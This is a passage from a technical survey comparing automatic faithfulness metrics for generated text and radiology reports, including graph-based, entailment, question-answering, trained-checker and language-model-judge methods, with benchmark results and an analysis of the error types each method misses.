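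The table gives Pearson correlations between several metrics and human ratings of single texts. METEOR and BLEURT both compare a text with a reference. METEOR measures word overlap, counting synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, while BLEURT is a model trained partly on human ratings.

| Metric | Meaning, 2017 | Correctness, 2020 | Coverage of the data, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity score | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
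| BLEU | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| BLEURT | not tested | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The entity score beat BLEU each time but lost to METEOR in 2017 and to BLEURT on correctness in 2020. It did best on coverage, which it was designed to measure. The figures include only texts in which the program flagged an entity as missing: 822 of the 2,007 rated texts in 2017 and 470 of the 2,848 in 2020. Correlations over all the texts tended to be lower.

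Faille and colleagues also looked at 41 texts from 2017 that had the lowest human rating for meaning but an entity score above 0.9.

| What was wrong | Texts |
|---|---|
| All entities present, but the meaning was wrong, usually because of a relation | 25 |
| Invented entities | 9 |
| Missing entities | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 |

The metric cannot detect most of these errors because it checks neither relations nor additions. The last row shows that the human ratings also contained mistakes.

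Faille and colleagues ran the program in reverse to find additions, which are entities in the text that weren't in the graph. One system, for example, replaced the musician Andrew Rayel with Aaron Turner. In 2020, the share of texts with an invented entity was at most 3% for 14 of the 16 systems, and 7% and 16% for the other two. These figures include false alarms.

### Checking every triple

*FactSpotter* (Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu, 2023) checks relations as well as entities. It uses a small language model that takes one triple from the gold graph and the whole text, and estimates the probability that the text expresses the triple correctly. The text's score is the average over all the triples in the graph.

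Training FactSpotter requires no human ratings. Collections such as WebNLG already pair each graph with a human-written text, so each triple and its text form a correct example. For each correct example, the researchers made one incorrect example, usually by changing the triple. They might pair the text "The Myth of Sisyphus was written by Albert Camus" with a triple that names Simone de Beauvoir as the author. In about 10% of cases they changed the text instead, for example by deleting the author's name. On test examples of the same kind from five collections, FactSpotter was right 95% to 99% of the time.

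It also ranked whole systems much as people did. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of nine systems from 2017 and 16 from 2020. "Relevance" means that a text includes only what is in the data.

| Metric | Meaning, 2017 | Coverage, 2020 | Relevance, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSpotter | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| BLEURT | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| METEOR | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| BLEU | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

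The high correlation with relevance is surprising, since FactSpotter only looks for facts that should be in the text. If a program expressed all seven facts about the museum and then added that the mayor cut the ribbon, every triple could still get full marks. The correlation is probably high because systems that leave facts out also tend to invent them. Across the 16 systems, human ratings for coverage and relevance had a correlation of 0.93. A system that covered everything but added false details would not fit this pattern, and FactSpotter could rate it much too high.

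FactSpotter's advantage disappears for single texts. Its scores for each system's individual texts had an average correlation of 0.40 with human ratings of coverage in 2020, compared with 0.43 for BLEURT. This is partly because the human ratings are noisy, as one annotator's ratings had a correlation of only 0.37 with the average of the others.

The researchers also used FactSpotter to estimate how often newer models, based on the language model T5, leave out or garble a fact. It flagged at least one such fact in 5.8% of the texts generated from the 2017 WebNLG data and 12.6% of those from the 2020 data. Some of these flags must be false alarms, because FactSpotter rejected 6.4% of the correct examples in its 2020 test. But among the 20 generated texts with the lowest scores, only four were correct rewordings.

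### A graph for radiology reports

Where a document has no gold graph, experts in a narrow field can still design a standard way to extract a graph from it. A radiology report usually has a findings section, which describes what a scan shows, and an "impression", which summarises the findings. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, designed a scheme for both sections of chest X-ray reports. It has four types of entity:

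| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | "lung" |
| Observation, definitely present | "effusion" in "small effusion" |
| Observation, uncertain | "pneumonia" in "possible pneumonia" |
| Observation, definitely absent | "pneumothorax" in "no pneumothorax" |

Three relations connect the entities. "Located at" links an observation to a body part, "modify" links a word such as "small" to the word it describes, and "suggestive of" links one observation to another that it suggests.

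Recording absent findings is important because radiologists spend much of a report ruling things out. In the 500 reports that radiologists annotated for the project, about a fifth of the observations were labeled absent. The word "no" changes the entity's label, so the graph keeps negations that ordinary triples can lose.

Jain and colleagues used the annotated reports to train a program that builds the graphs. They tested it on 100 other reports from two hospitals, each annotated separately by two radiologists. The program's F1 was 0.94 and 0.91 for entities at the two hospitals, and 0.82 and 0.73 for relations. The radiologists' benchmark for relations was 0.95 at one hospital but 0.75 at the other, so even experts don't always draw the same graph.

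Only the graphs the radiologists annotated by hand are gold-standard. For any other report, the graph contains the program's errors, along with any mistakes the radiologist made when reading the scan.

### How RadGraph F1 works

RadGraph F1 compares the graph of a machine-written report with the graph of a radiologist's report for the same scan. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a review, describes the steps:

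1. The RadGraph program turns both reports into graphs.
2. Two entities match if they have the same text and the same type.
3. Two relations match if they have the same type and connect the same entities.
4. The score is the average of the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations.

Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around a lung. The graph has five entities ("small", "left", "pleural", "effusion" and "pneumothorax", which is marked absent) and three relations ("small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural"). If the program extracts everything correctly, three machine-written reports would score as follows.

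| Machine-written report | Correct? | Entity F1 | Relation F1 | RadGraph F1 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small left effusion. No pneumothorax. | yes | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | no | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax. | no | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The correct report gets the lowest RadGraph F1. A doctor would understand "left effusion", but leaving out "pleural" removes one entity and changes two relations. The invented pneumothorax, a potentially life-threatening condition, changes only one label out of five. RadGraph F1 counts the change from absent to present as a mismatch but gives it no more weight than any other, much as ROUGE weights all words equally.

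RadGraph F1 also exists in several versions. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the versions match entities and relations differently, so results from different papers may not be comparable. *RadGraph2* (2023) extended the scheme to changes in a disease over time. Researchers still use the original. For example, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) reports RadGraph F1 and trains its model with a reward based on RadGraph.

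### Agreement with radiologists

The usual test for these metrics is ReXVal, a collection of 50 chest X-ray studies. Each study has a radiologist's report and four other reports, and six radiologists counted the errors in each of the four. In the first results, from 2022, RadGraph F1 was slightly behind BERTScore. Kendall's tau with the total number of errors was 0.50 for BERTScore and 0.46 for both RadGraph F1 and BLEU. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, a review, however, calls RadGraph F1 the single metric closest to the radiologists' judgement.

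However, the four other reports in ReXVal are real reports about other patients, which the researchers picked because they scored highly on one of four automatic metrics (*RadRef*, 2026). Radiologists wrote them all, so they may not contain the kinds of errors that a model makes.

Xu and colleagues tested the metrics on 624 reports that three models wrote for 208 X-ray reference texts. Radiologists marked the clinically significant errors. The table gives Kendall's tau between each metric and the number of these errors, with signs reversed so that a positive value means higher scores tend to go with fewer errors.

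| Metric | Tau |
|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.18 |
| SRR-BERT | 0.13 |
| RadCliQ | 0.11 |
| ROUGE | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.01 |
| BLEU | −0.03 |

GREEN is a language-model judge, SRR-BERT compares 55 diagnostic labels, and RadCliQ combines several metrics, including RadGraph F1. The figures for the last four metrics were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so RadGraph F1 was no better than counting words on these reports.

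These figures pool findings sections with impressions, which could hide some agreement. When Xu and colleagues compared only the three models' impressions of the same scan, the best metrics were BERTScore, at 0.23, and ROUGE, at 0.22, while RadGraph F1 was not among the top three. The estimates for BERTScore and ROUGE are very uncertain because they come from only 57 studies, but they suggest that ROUGE has some value for choosing between short summaries of the same case.

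### Judging whole findings

Newer metrics use a language model to compare complete findings instead of single words and links. GREEN counts the findings that match the reference and the clinically significant errors:

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

In the example above, the report with the invented pneumothorax would score 0.5 because it has one matched finding (the effusion) and one significant error. The correct report that omits "pleural" should score 1.

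*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) goes further by recording every decision. A language model lists the findings in each report, including normal ones, and pairs those that concern the same thing. Rules and the model then grade how serious each difference is, such as a wrong side or size. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors, including findings that the machine-written report missed and findings that the reference doesn't support.

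On ReXVal, RadMatch had a tau of 0.79 with the radiologists' error counts, close to the 0.81 between the radiologists themselves. The published figures for GREEN and CRIMSON, another language-model metric from 2026, are 0.63 and 0.65. On the reports that Xu and colleagues collected, RadMatch reached 0.52, more than twice the score of any earlier metric.

The structured comparison doesn't explain this improvement, though. When Corbière and colleagues directly asked the same language model how many significant errors a report contained, tau was 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on the other collection, slightly higher than with RadMatch. The benefit of separate findings is that people can check them. Radiologists reviewed RadMatch's output on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. They agreed less often with its severity ratings, and downgraded or rejected 25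 of the 100 errors it had labelled significant.

RadMatch's results also show why a metric should count omissions. On ReXVal, counting only unsupported findings gave a tau of 0.50 for agreement with the radiologists, counting only missed findings gave 0.73, and counting both gave 0.79.

Counting only omissions would also be a mistake. Corbière and colleagues compared models with a fixed report that describes a healthy patient whatever the scan shows, so it invents no diseases but misses every real one. On one large collection of chest X-rays, the fixed report averaged 2.53 significant errors, compared with 2.08 for the best model. On CT scans, which are more detailed, models did significantly worse than the fixed report in 38 of 41 tests because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. One model claimed that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 86% of the cases where the radiologist's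 report described a prostate.

Like RadGraph F1, RadMatch relies on the radiologist's report being complete. If the radiologist doesn't mention an abnormality, RadMatch counts it as absent, so a model that correctly reports one the radiologist missed gets an extra error.

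## Do graph-based metrics do better than other faithfulness metrics?

There is no good evidence that graph-based metrics do better. Some have beaten particular rivals in tests by their own developers, but the large comparisons that could settle the question have mostly left them out. In those comparisons, language models and smaller checkers trained for the task score highest, and both work on ordinary text rather than graphs.

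### The main rivals

Entailment models were first trained on general collections of sentence pairs, and *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that this training transferred poorly to summaries. SummaC, from 2022, reduced the mismatch by comparing each summary sentence with each source sentence. One version takes the best match score for each summary sentence and averages those scores.

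Small entailment models can still do badly on specialised text. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used one to score three language models' summaries of clinical trials. Its scores correlated at 0.30 with one annotator's overall ratings of 51 summaries, but at −0.06 with the ratings for unsupported claims, the most common fault. Williams suggests that the model misses plausible additions because they don't contradict the trial record. That can't be the whole explanation, since an entailment model should also give a low score to a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The average probability of entailment was only 0.16 to 0.25, so the model was probably giving low scores to good and bad sentences alike.

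Question-answering metrics check whether the source and the summary give the same answers to a set of questions. FEQA (2020) writes questions whose answers are in the summary, answers them again from the source, and counts the words the two answers share. For the false sentence "Per Dahl thanked Ida Holm", the question might be "Who thanked Ida Holm?" The summary's answer is Per Dahl, but the museum article has no answer, so the score falls. QAFactEval (2022) uses a better question writer and a trained model to compare the answers. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, these changes improved results by 14% on a set of earlier benchmarks. Question answering is a bit like checking a triple with one part blanked out, and it has a similar weakness, because a badly written question can lower the score of a true statement.

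Other checkers learn from artificial errors. A program created the training data for FactCC (2020) by altering correct sentences, for instance by swapping names or adding a "not". *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a more elaborate method, in which language models split a claim into facts, write two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined, and work all the sentences into a document. Leaving out one of these sentences usually produces a document that no longer supports the claim. A small model trained on such examples has to combine information from different places, a skill it wouldn't learn from matching single sentences.

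A language-model judge needs no special training. It receives the source, the summary and an instruction to look for unsupported content, and it can explain its verdict. But every check costs money, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that verdicts can change with the prompt or from run to run. Judges can also use a gold graph directly. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), an annotator found 11 texts missing one of their input triples. One judge caught 10 of them and another caught 9.

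### How to score a checker

Suppose a metric gives four faithful summaries scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unfaithful ones 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts three of the four faithful summaries (75%) and rejects one of the two unfaithful ones (50%). Balanced accuracy is the average of those two percentages, here 62.5%.

Plain accuracy would be misleading on most collections. In SummEval, 81.6% of the summaries count as faithful, so a program that labeled every summary faithful would score 81.6% on accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy.

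Balanced accuracy also depends heavily on the cut-off. In the example, raising the cut-off to 0.65 lifts balanced accuracy to 87.5%, even though the scores stay the same. Results are therefore hard to compare if one developer tuned the cut-off on similar data and another left it at 0.5.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. The curve shows how many faithful and unfaithful summaries a metric accepts as the cut-off moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random faithful summary scores above a random unfaithful one. The example has 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful summary. The metric orders all but one correctly, scoring a faithful summary 0.4 and an unfaithful one 0.6, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875.

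### Pairs that differ by one error

Real summaries differ in length, subject and number of errors, so it's hard to know which difference a metric responds to. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by having people insert one error into a CNN/Daily Mail reference summary with the smallest possible edit. It contains 889 pairs of original and edited summaries, 693 with a prescribed type of error and 196 with an error of the writer's choice. All the metrics, even ROUGE, compared the summaries with the source.

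The table gives results for the prescribed errors. BARTScore uses the probability that a summarising model assigns to the summary, and DAE checks each grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject.

| Metric | Pairs in the right order | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.601 |
| DAE | 87.9% | 0.637 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.715 |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 0.559 |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 0.532 |
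| FactCC | 59.5% | 0.572 |

BARTScore almost always scores the false version of a summary below the original, but it separates faithful summaries from unfaithful ones poorly in general. This happens when scores vary more between articles than between a correct summary and its false version. If two correct summaries score 0.9 and 0.5, and their false versions score 0.85 and 0.45, the metric orders both pairs correctly. But the second correct summary scores far below the first false one, so the AUC is only 3/4. Such a metric can help in choosing between two versions of a summary, but not in deciding whether a single summary is good enough to publish.

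FactCC ordered fewer pairs correctly than ROUGE-2, and on the freely chosen errors it got 48.0% right, about what guessing would give. Its training on artificial errors evidently didn't carry over to errors that people invent.

Most metrics had more trouble with errors that used information from the article than with errors that introduced new information. They also missed some subtle changes. One article described a burglary through a lift shaft shared by several businesses. When a writer changed "communal" to "private", only 4 of the 12 metrics gave the false version a lower score, compared with 9 when another writer changed the lift shaft to a staircase.

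But the errors in the edited summaries may not be typical. Ma and colleagues found that a BART summariser gave these summaries much lower probabilities than its own output, so such a model would not make most of these errors.

### Results on shared benchmarks

TRUE (2022) put 11 existing collections into one format, with each text labeled faithful or unfaithful, and compared 12 metrics by AUC. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that entailment and question-answering metrics did best, though both were less reliable on long texts. AggreFact (2022) combined several collections of news summaries, mostly written by models that are now obsolete.

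LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced, covers more recent models and more kinds of text. It combines ten collections of human-labelled claims, including claims from news summaries, meeting summaries and answers to search queries. The table gives balanced accuracy with an untuned cut-off, and the cost of checking all 13,000 test claims at 2024 prices.

| Checker | Type | XSum summaries | All ten collections | Cost |
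|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | judge | 76.5 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck | trained checker | 74.3 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | judge | 72.4 | 74.1 | $165 |
| AlignScore | trained checker | 71.4 | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| SummaC | entailment | 61.5 | 67.9 | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | question answering | 62.1 | 66.5 | $1.87 |
| DAE | grammatical links | 59.1 | 64.9 | $0.26 |

MiniCheck came within a point of GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. QAFactEval, the best metric in BUMP by AUC, scored well below both. It cost more than the other small checkers because it runs several models in turn.

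No metric in the table extracts triples. DAE comes closest because it checks links between words. It finished last of the seven, but it did much better in BUMP, where the summaries came from CNN/Daily Mail and each had one inserted error.

### Summaries on which detectors disagree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from hard cases. They took summaries by ten language models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and chose the passages whose summaries five popular detectors disagreed about most. Eleven annotators labelled 660 summaries. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.9%, worse than guessing.

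The way FaithBench's summaries were selected explains much of these poor results. If two detectors disagree on every summary in a set, exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies must average 50%, however good they are on ordinary summaries. FaithBench is better for finding out what confuses detectors than for estimating how often they fail. Its summaries are also two years old, so we can learn little from it about the errors that the newest models make.

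Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested detectors on FaithBench again but left out the borderline cases. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, a company that makes a detector. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best, with 68.8%, and it reached 82.6% on a part of AggreFact with summaries by older systems. When the researchers also showed o3-mini nine other summaries of the same passage with the annotators' comments, its score on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. This method is useful for ranking new models on a fixed set of passages, but it can't help with a new document, for which there are no annotated summaries.

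### FaithLens

The best specialised checker in this group is FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model from December 2025. To train it, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model write explanations for training examples and kept the explanations that made the right verdict more probable. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct verdicts and explanations that led a weaker model to the right verdict.

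They tested it on 12 collections, 11 of them from a version of LLM-AggreFact without the examples that other researchers had found ambiguous or mislabelled. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

| Checker | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | $1.20 |
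| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 80.7 | not given |
| FactCG | 78.2 | not given |

With 1,200 examples, chance alone would move either score by about a point, so the lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to be meaningful. The difference in cost is real, though, and matters to anyone who checks thousands of summaries. The scores can't be compared with those from 2024 because both the examples and the statistic have changed.

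FaithLens also weakens the argument that users need triples to understand a verdict. In a comparison of 120 explanations, human judges found FaithLens's more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. A helpful explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict, but the same is true of the triples GraphCheck highlights.

Graphs did play a part in training two of these checkers. FactCG's developers used graphs to write claims that connect several facts from a document, and Si and colleagues trained FaithLens on the same data. So graphs may be more useful for producing difficult training examples than for checking summaries, although Si and colleagues didn't test what the graph-based examples contributed.

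### Where the graph-based metrics stand

Tamber and colleagues, BUMP, LLM-AggreFact, FaithBench and FaithLens together compare dozens of checkers, but none of these checkers extracts triples from the summary and verifies them. These benchmarks therefore don't show how graph-based metrics rank against the others.

Most of the evidence on graph-based metrics comes from their developers. FactGraph beat a text-only classifier, GraphEval improved on the entailment models it uses, and SRLScore showed no statistically significant difference from specialised competing metrics. Developers choose the comparison methods, the data and often the cut-off, so these results are weaker evidence than a ranking in an independent test. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, treats every score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark. If a method has been tested on only two or three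 datasets, its score may depend heavily on those datasets.

Fischer and colleagues compared a triple-based metric with other kinds of faithfulness metric, and it ranked last of seven. But they extracted the triples with open extraction, which language models have since improved on.

In a rough comparison, GraphCheck's 72.9% on XSum summaries would put it between Claude 3 Opus and MiniCheck in the 2024 table, if the test examples are the same. That is respectable, but GraphCheck needs a 70-billion-parameter model and two rounds of extraction, while MiniCheck has fewer than a billion parameters.

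GraphEval's best balanced accuracy was 78.1% on the 235 CNN/Daily Mail summaries that Wang and colleagues collected. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave the same summaries to two inexpensive models from 2025, using a short prompt and no graph. GPT-5 Mini agreed with the human labels on 86.0% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 87.7%. These are plain accuracies, but balanced accuracy would be nearly the same because about half of the summaries contain errors. The comparison is unfair to the triple-based method, because GraphEval used much older models. Someone choosing a checker today would still do better with the plain prompt, unless a new version of GraphEval matched its accuracy.

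### Does splitting a summary into facts help?

Triples are one way to split a summary into small pieces. If splitting doesn't help, there is less reason to use most graph-based metrics. Tamber and colleagues checked summaries whole and then as lists of short claims extracted by Llama 3.3. The table gives average balanced accuracy over four collections.

| Checker | Whole summary | Separate claims | Change |
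|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, large version | 58.3 | 65.2 | +6.9 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 62.5 | 68.8 | +6.3 |
| HHEM-2.1 | 65.8 | 67.1 | +1.3 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 | 71.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4 | 72.3 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 73.0 | −4.4 |

The smaller checkers scored higher when summaries were split than when they were checked whole, while the larger ones scored lower. For Llama and GPT-4o, the prompts also differed, and the table uses the better of two prompts for whole summaries, so splitting may not explain the entire drop.

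Further splitting single sentences into facts makes little difference. In *MiniCheck*, this raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4 and one version of SummaC's by 3.3. It also raised the cost of using GPT-4 from $107 to $212. Si and colleagues found changes of between −0.2 and +0.5 points across ten checkers, and only GPT-5.2's score fell.

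Rejecting a summary whenever any one of its facts is rejected can lower accuracy. Suppose a summary has ten facts, and a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true facts, independently. It will accept a faithful summary only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. If it also catches 80% of false facts, it will reject a summary with one false fact 87% of the time, partly because of false alarms about the other nine. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is about 74%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% per fact would raise it to 86%, even if the checker caught no more of the false facts.

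Splitting a summary can help a weak checker by giving it less to read at once. A strong checker can already handle the whole summary, and splitting removes context and adds chances for a false alarm. GraphEval's average gain of 6.2 points came from specialised entailment models, so it may not carry over to a strong checker. Splitting still shows the reader where an error is, which may justify losing a point or two of accuracy.

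The number of checks also grows quickly. In *MiniCheck*'s example, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

### What agreement with people proves

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree about faithfulness. In FaithBench, where most of the annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose after discussion to 0.75 for clear cases, but only to 0.58 when the annotators had to separate out questionable ones. Bao and colleagues conclude that even professionals miss hallucinations.

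Some of the standard labels seem to be wrong. Atasoy and colleagues re-examined summaries for which the label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. When both models contradicted the label, two of the paper's authors reviewed the case, and they sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from the collection by Wang and colleagues and 55 of 63 from SummEval. They could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. If the reviewers were right, 6% of the labels in Wang's collection are wrong, and a perfect checker could have scored no more than about 94% on it. That error is larger than the differences of a point or two between good checkers.

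The mistakes in human labels may also lean towards leniency. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule. They had five open language models judge each sentence in four collections, then compared the human label for the whole summary with the lowest sentence verdict and with the average. The human labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five on the other two. It looks as if many annotators accept a summary when most of it is right.

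A model's mistakes on single sentences could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest verdict much more than the average. Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and calculated that the models' error rates were too low to explain the pattern. They also reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but all five models had flagged. Of 78 sentences that every model had flagged, the reviewer confirmed 61 as unfaithful.

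Lenient labels affect graph-based metrics differently because the metrics combine their verdicts in different ways. GraphEval rejects a summary for a single bad triple, as the definition requires, so some of its correct warnings will count as false alarms when the labels are lenient. SRLScore and HalluGraph give partial credit, which is closer to what annotators seem to do. Such metrics could agree more with annotators but be worse at showing whether a summary is free of errors.

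### Facts or surface features?

A metric's scores can also match human judgments without the metric checking facts. Copied text is usually faithful, so a metric that only rewards copying will seem to check facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics for such shortcuts, though none was graph-based.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap, and used its results to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. The drop was sharpest for older metrics, including a version of SummaC.

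Next, they took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with small edits, and compared how much each metric's score changed after the correction and after harmless rewording. A good metric's score should rise after the correction and barely move after the rewording. SummaC's score hardly changed after the corrections. For most metrics, adding a random source sentence to an unfaithful summary raised the score about as much as correcting the error did, or more. GPT-4o mini as a judge was the exception, since its scores rose after corrections and stayed fairly steady otherwise.

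Empty phrases also raised scores. Adding "the document discusses" to the end of a summary typically raised the scores of SummaC and the trained checkers by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as a real correction. A developer who trained a summariser to score well on one of these metrics might well get summaries full of such phrases.

Ramprasad and Wallace's test with copied sentences would probably inflate scores on some graph-based metrics too. If one of a summary's two triples is false, the source supports 1/2 of them. Adding a copied sentence with two more triples raises that share to 3/4 without removing the false one. GraphEval would still fail the summary because of the false triple.

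The judge had a different weakness, because its own knowledge sometimes influenced its choices. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, each with one summary that matched the altered article and another that was true but unsupported by it. It chose the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for a similar choice with unaltered articles. The rate is low, but the mistakes will be concentrated in documents that are wrong, out of date or fictional. If a judge's knowledge included the true cost of the museum repairs in Port Ellery, 5 million euros, it might reject a summary that faithfully gave the reporter's figure of 3 million.

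## Which errors do entity and relation checks miss?

An entity check misses errors that use only names found in the source. A triple check misses errors in words that triples leave out, such as "not", "may" and "if". Both can miss errors in how statements relate to each other.

### Seven types of error

Pagnoni and colleagues sorted errors into seven types in FRANK, their collection of 2,250 annotated news summaries. Relation, entity and circumstance errors occur within a single statement. Coreference errors (a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing) and discourse link errors (a wrong order or cause) occur between statements. The other two types are information from outside the article and grammar so bad that the sentence has no clear meaning.

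The examples in the table are adapted from theirs. The source reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. Scientists had sequenced the virus's DNA, identified possible vaccines and then run successful trials. Scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have started.

| Type | Share of faulty summaries | Example | Entity check | Triple check | Richer graph |
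|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 10% | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. | misses | catches | catches |
| Entity | 36% | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine. | misses | catches | catches |
| Circumstance | 13% | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. | misses | usually misses | catches |
| Coreference | 10% | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. | misses | may catch | may catch |
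| Discourse link | 3% | Scientists ran successful trials, then sequenced the virus's DNA. | misses | misses | may catch |
| Outside the article | 27% | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | catches | catches | catches |
| Grammar | 12% | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. | misses | may catch | may catch |

The last three columns are estimates that assume perfect extraction from both texts and count every unmatched fact as an error. A richer graph either adds roles such as time and place to each triple or represents the whole sentence. The shares add up to more than 100% because a summary can contain several types of error.

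FRANK classifies names that the article never mentions as "outside the article" errors. An entity check is mostly limited to this type, which makes up about a quarter of FRANK's errors. A perfect triple check would catch about two thirds of the errors, and one using a richer graph would catch about three quarters. Wrong relations between correct names are also common outside FRANK. Of the 41 badly rated texts that Faille and colleagues examined, 25 mentioned every entity but still had the wrong meaning.

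Real triple checks do much worse. Pagnoni and colleagues tested one that used open extraction and accepted a match if all three parts were similar enough in meaning. As expected from the table, it was most sensitive to errors within a single statement. But its partial Pearson correlation with human judgements was only 0.16 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.00 on XSum.

The mix of errors also changes as models improve. On CNN/Daily Mail, 75% of the summaries by the oldest model in FRANK were faulty, compared with 24% for BART. Multiplying these rates by each error type's share shows that entity errors fell from about 34% of summaries to 6%, while coreference errors fell only from 11% to 8%. The BART figures are rough because they probably come from only about 24 faulty summaries, since its shares are all close to multiples of 1/24. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and serious grammar errors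 are probably much rarer now.

People overlook coreference errors as well. When two of FRANK's three annotators marked one, the third usually saw no error at all. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and doesn't notice that the word has no antecedent in the summary. So the true share of these errors may be higher than 10%.

Most automatic metrics have trouble with errors between statements, such as coreference and link errors. In FRANK, DAE, which checks grammatical dependencies between words, did best on these errors. FactCC's scores were nearly uncorrelated with them, and the scores of two question-answering metrics were correlated in the wrong direction. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) found that three other metrics also generally did worst on this group. These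 errors are less of a problem in short summaries. *FRSUM* (2022) combined coreference, link and grammar errors into one category because they were so rare, and a one-sentence summary has little room for coreference or link errors.

### Words that triples leave out

In each row of this table, the summary is unfaithful, but a simple extractor could produce the same triples from both sentences.

| Change | Source | Summary | Triples from both | Possible remedy |
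|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Holm did not approve the plan. | Holm approved the plan. | (Holm, approved, plan) | a yes-or-no slot for negation |
| Certainty | The council may sell the museum. | The council will sell the museum. | (council, sell, museum) | a label for certainty |
| Quantity | The repairs cost up to 3 million euros. | The repairs cost over 3 million euros. | (repairs, cost, 3 million euros) | a label for "up to" or "over" |
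| Condition | The city will close the museum if the grant ends. | The city will close the museum. | (city, close, museum) | a link to the condition |
| Cause | Holm left the museum because the council cut its budget. | The council cut the museum's budget because Holm left. | (Holm, left, museum), (council, cut, budget) | a link from cause to effect |
| Speaker | The union says the city will close the museum. | The mayor says the city will close the museum. | (city, close, museum) | a label for who said it |

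An entity check would miss the first five changes too. It would catch the last only if the source never mentions the mayor and the tagger treats "mayor" as an entity.

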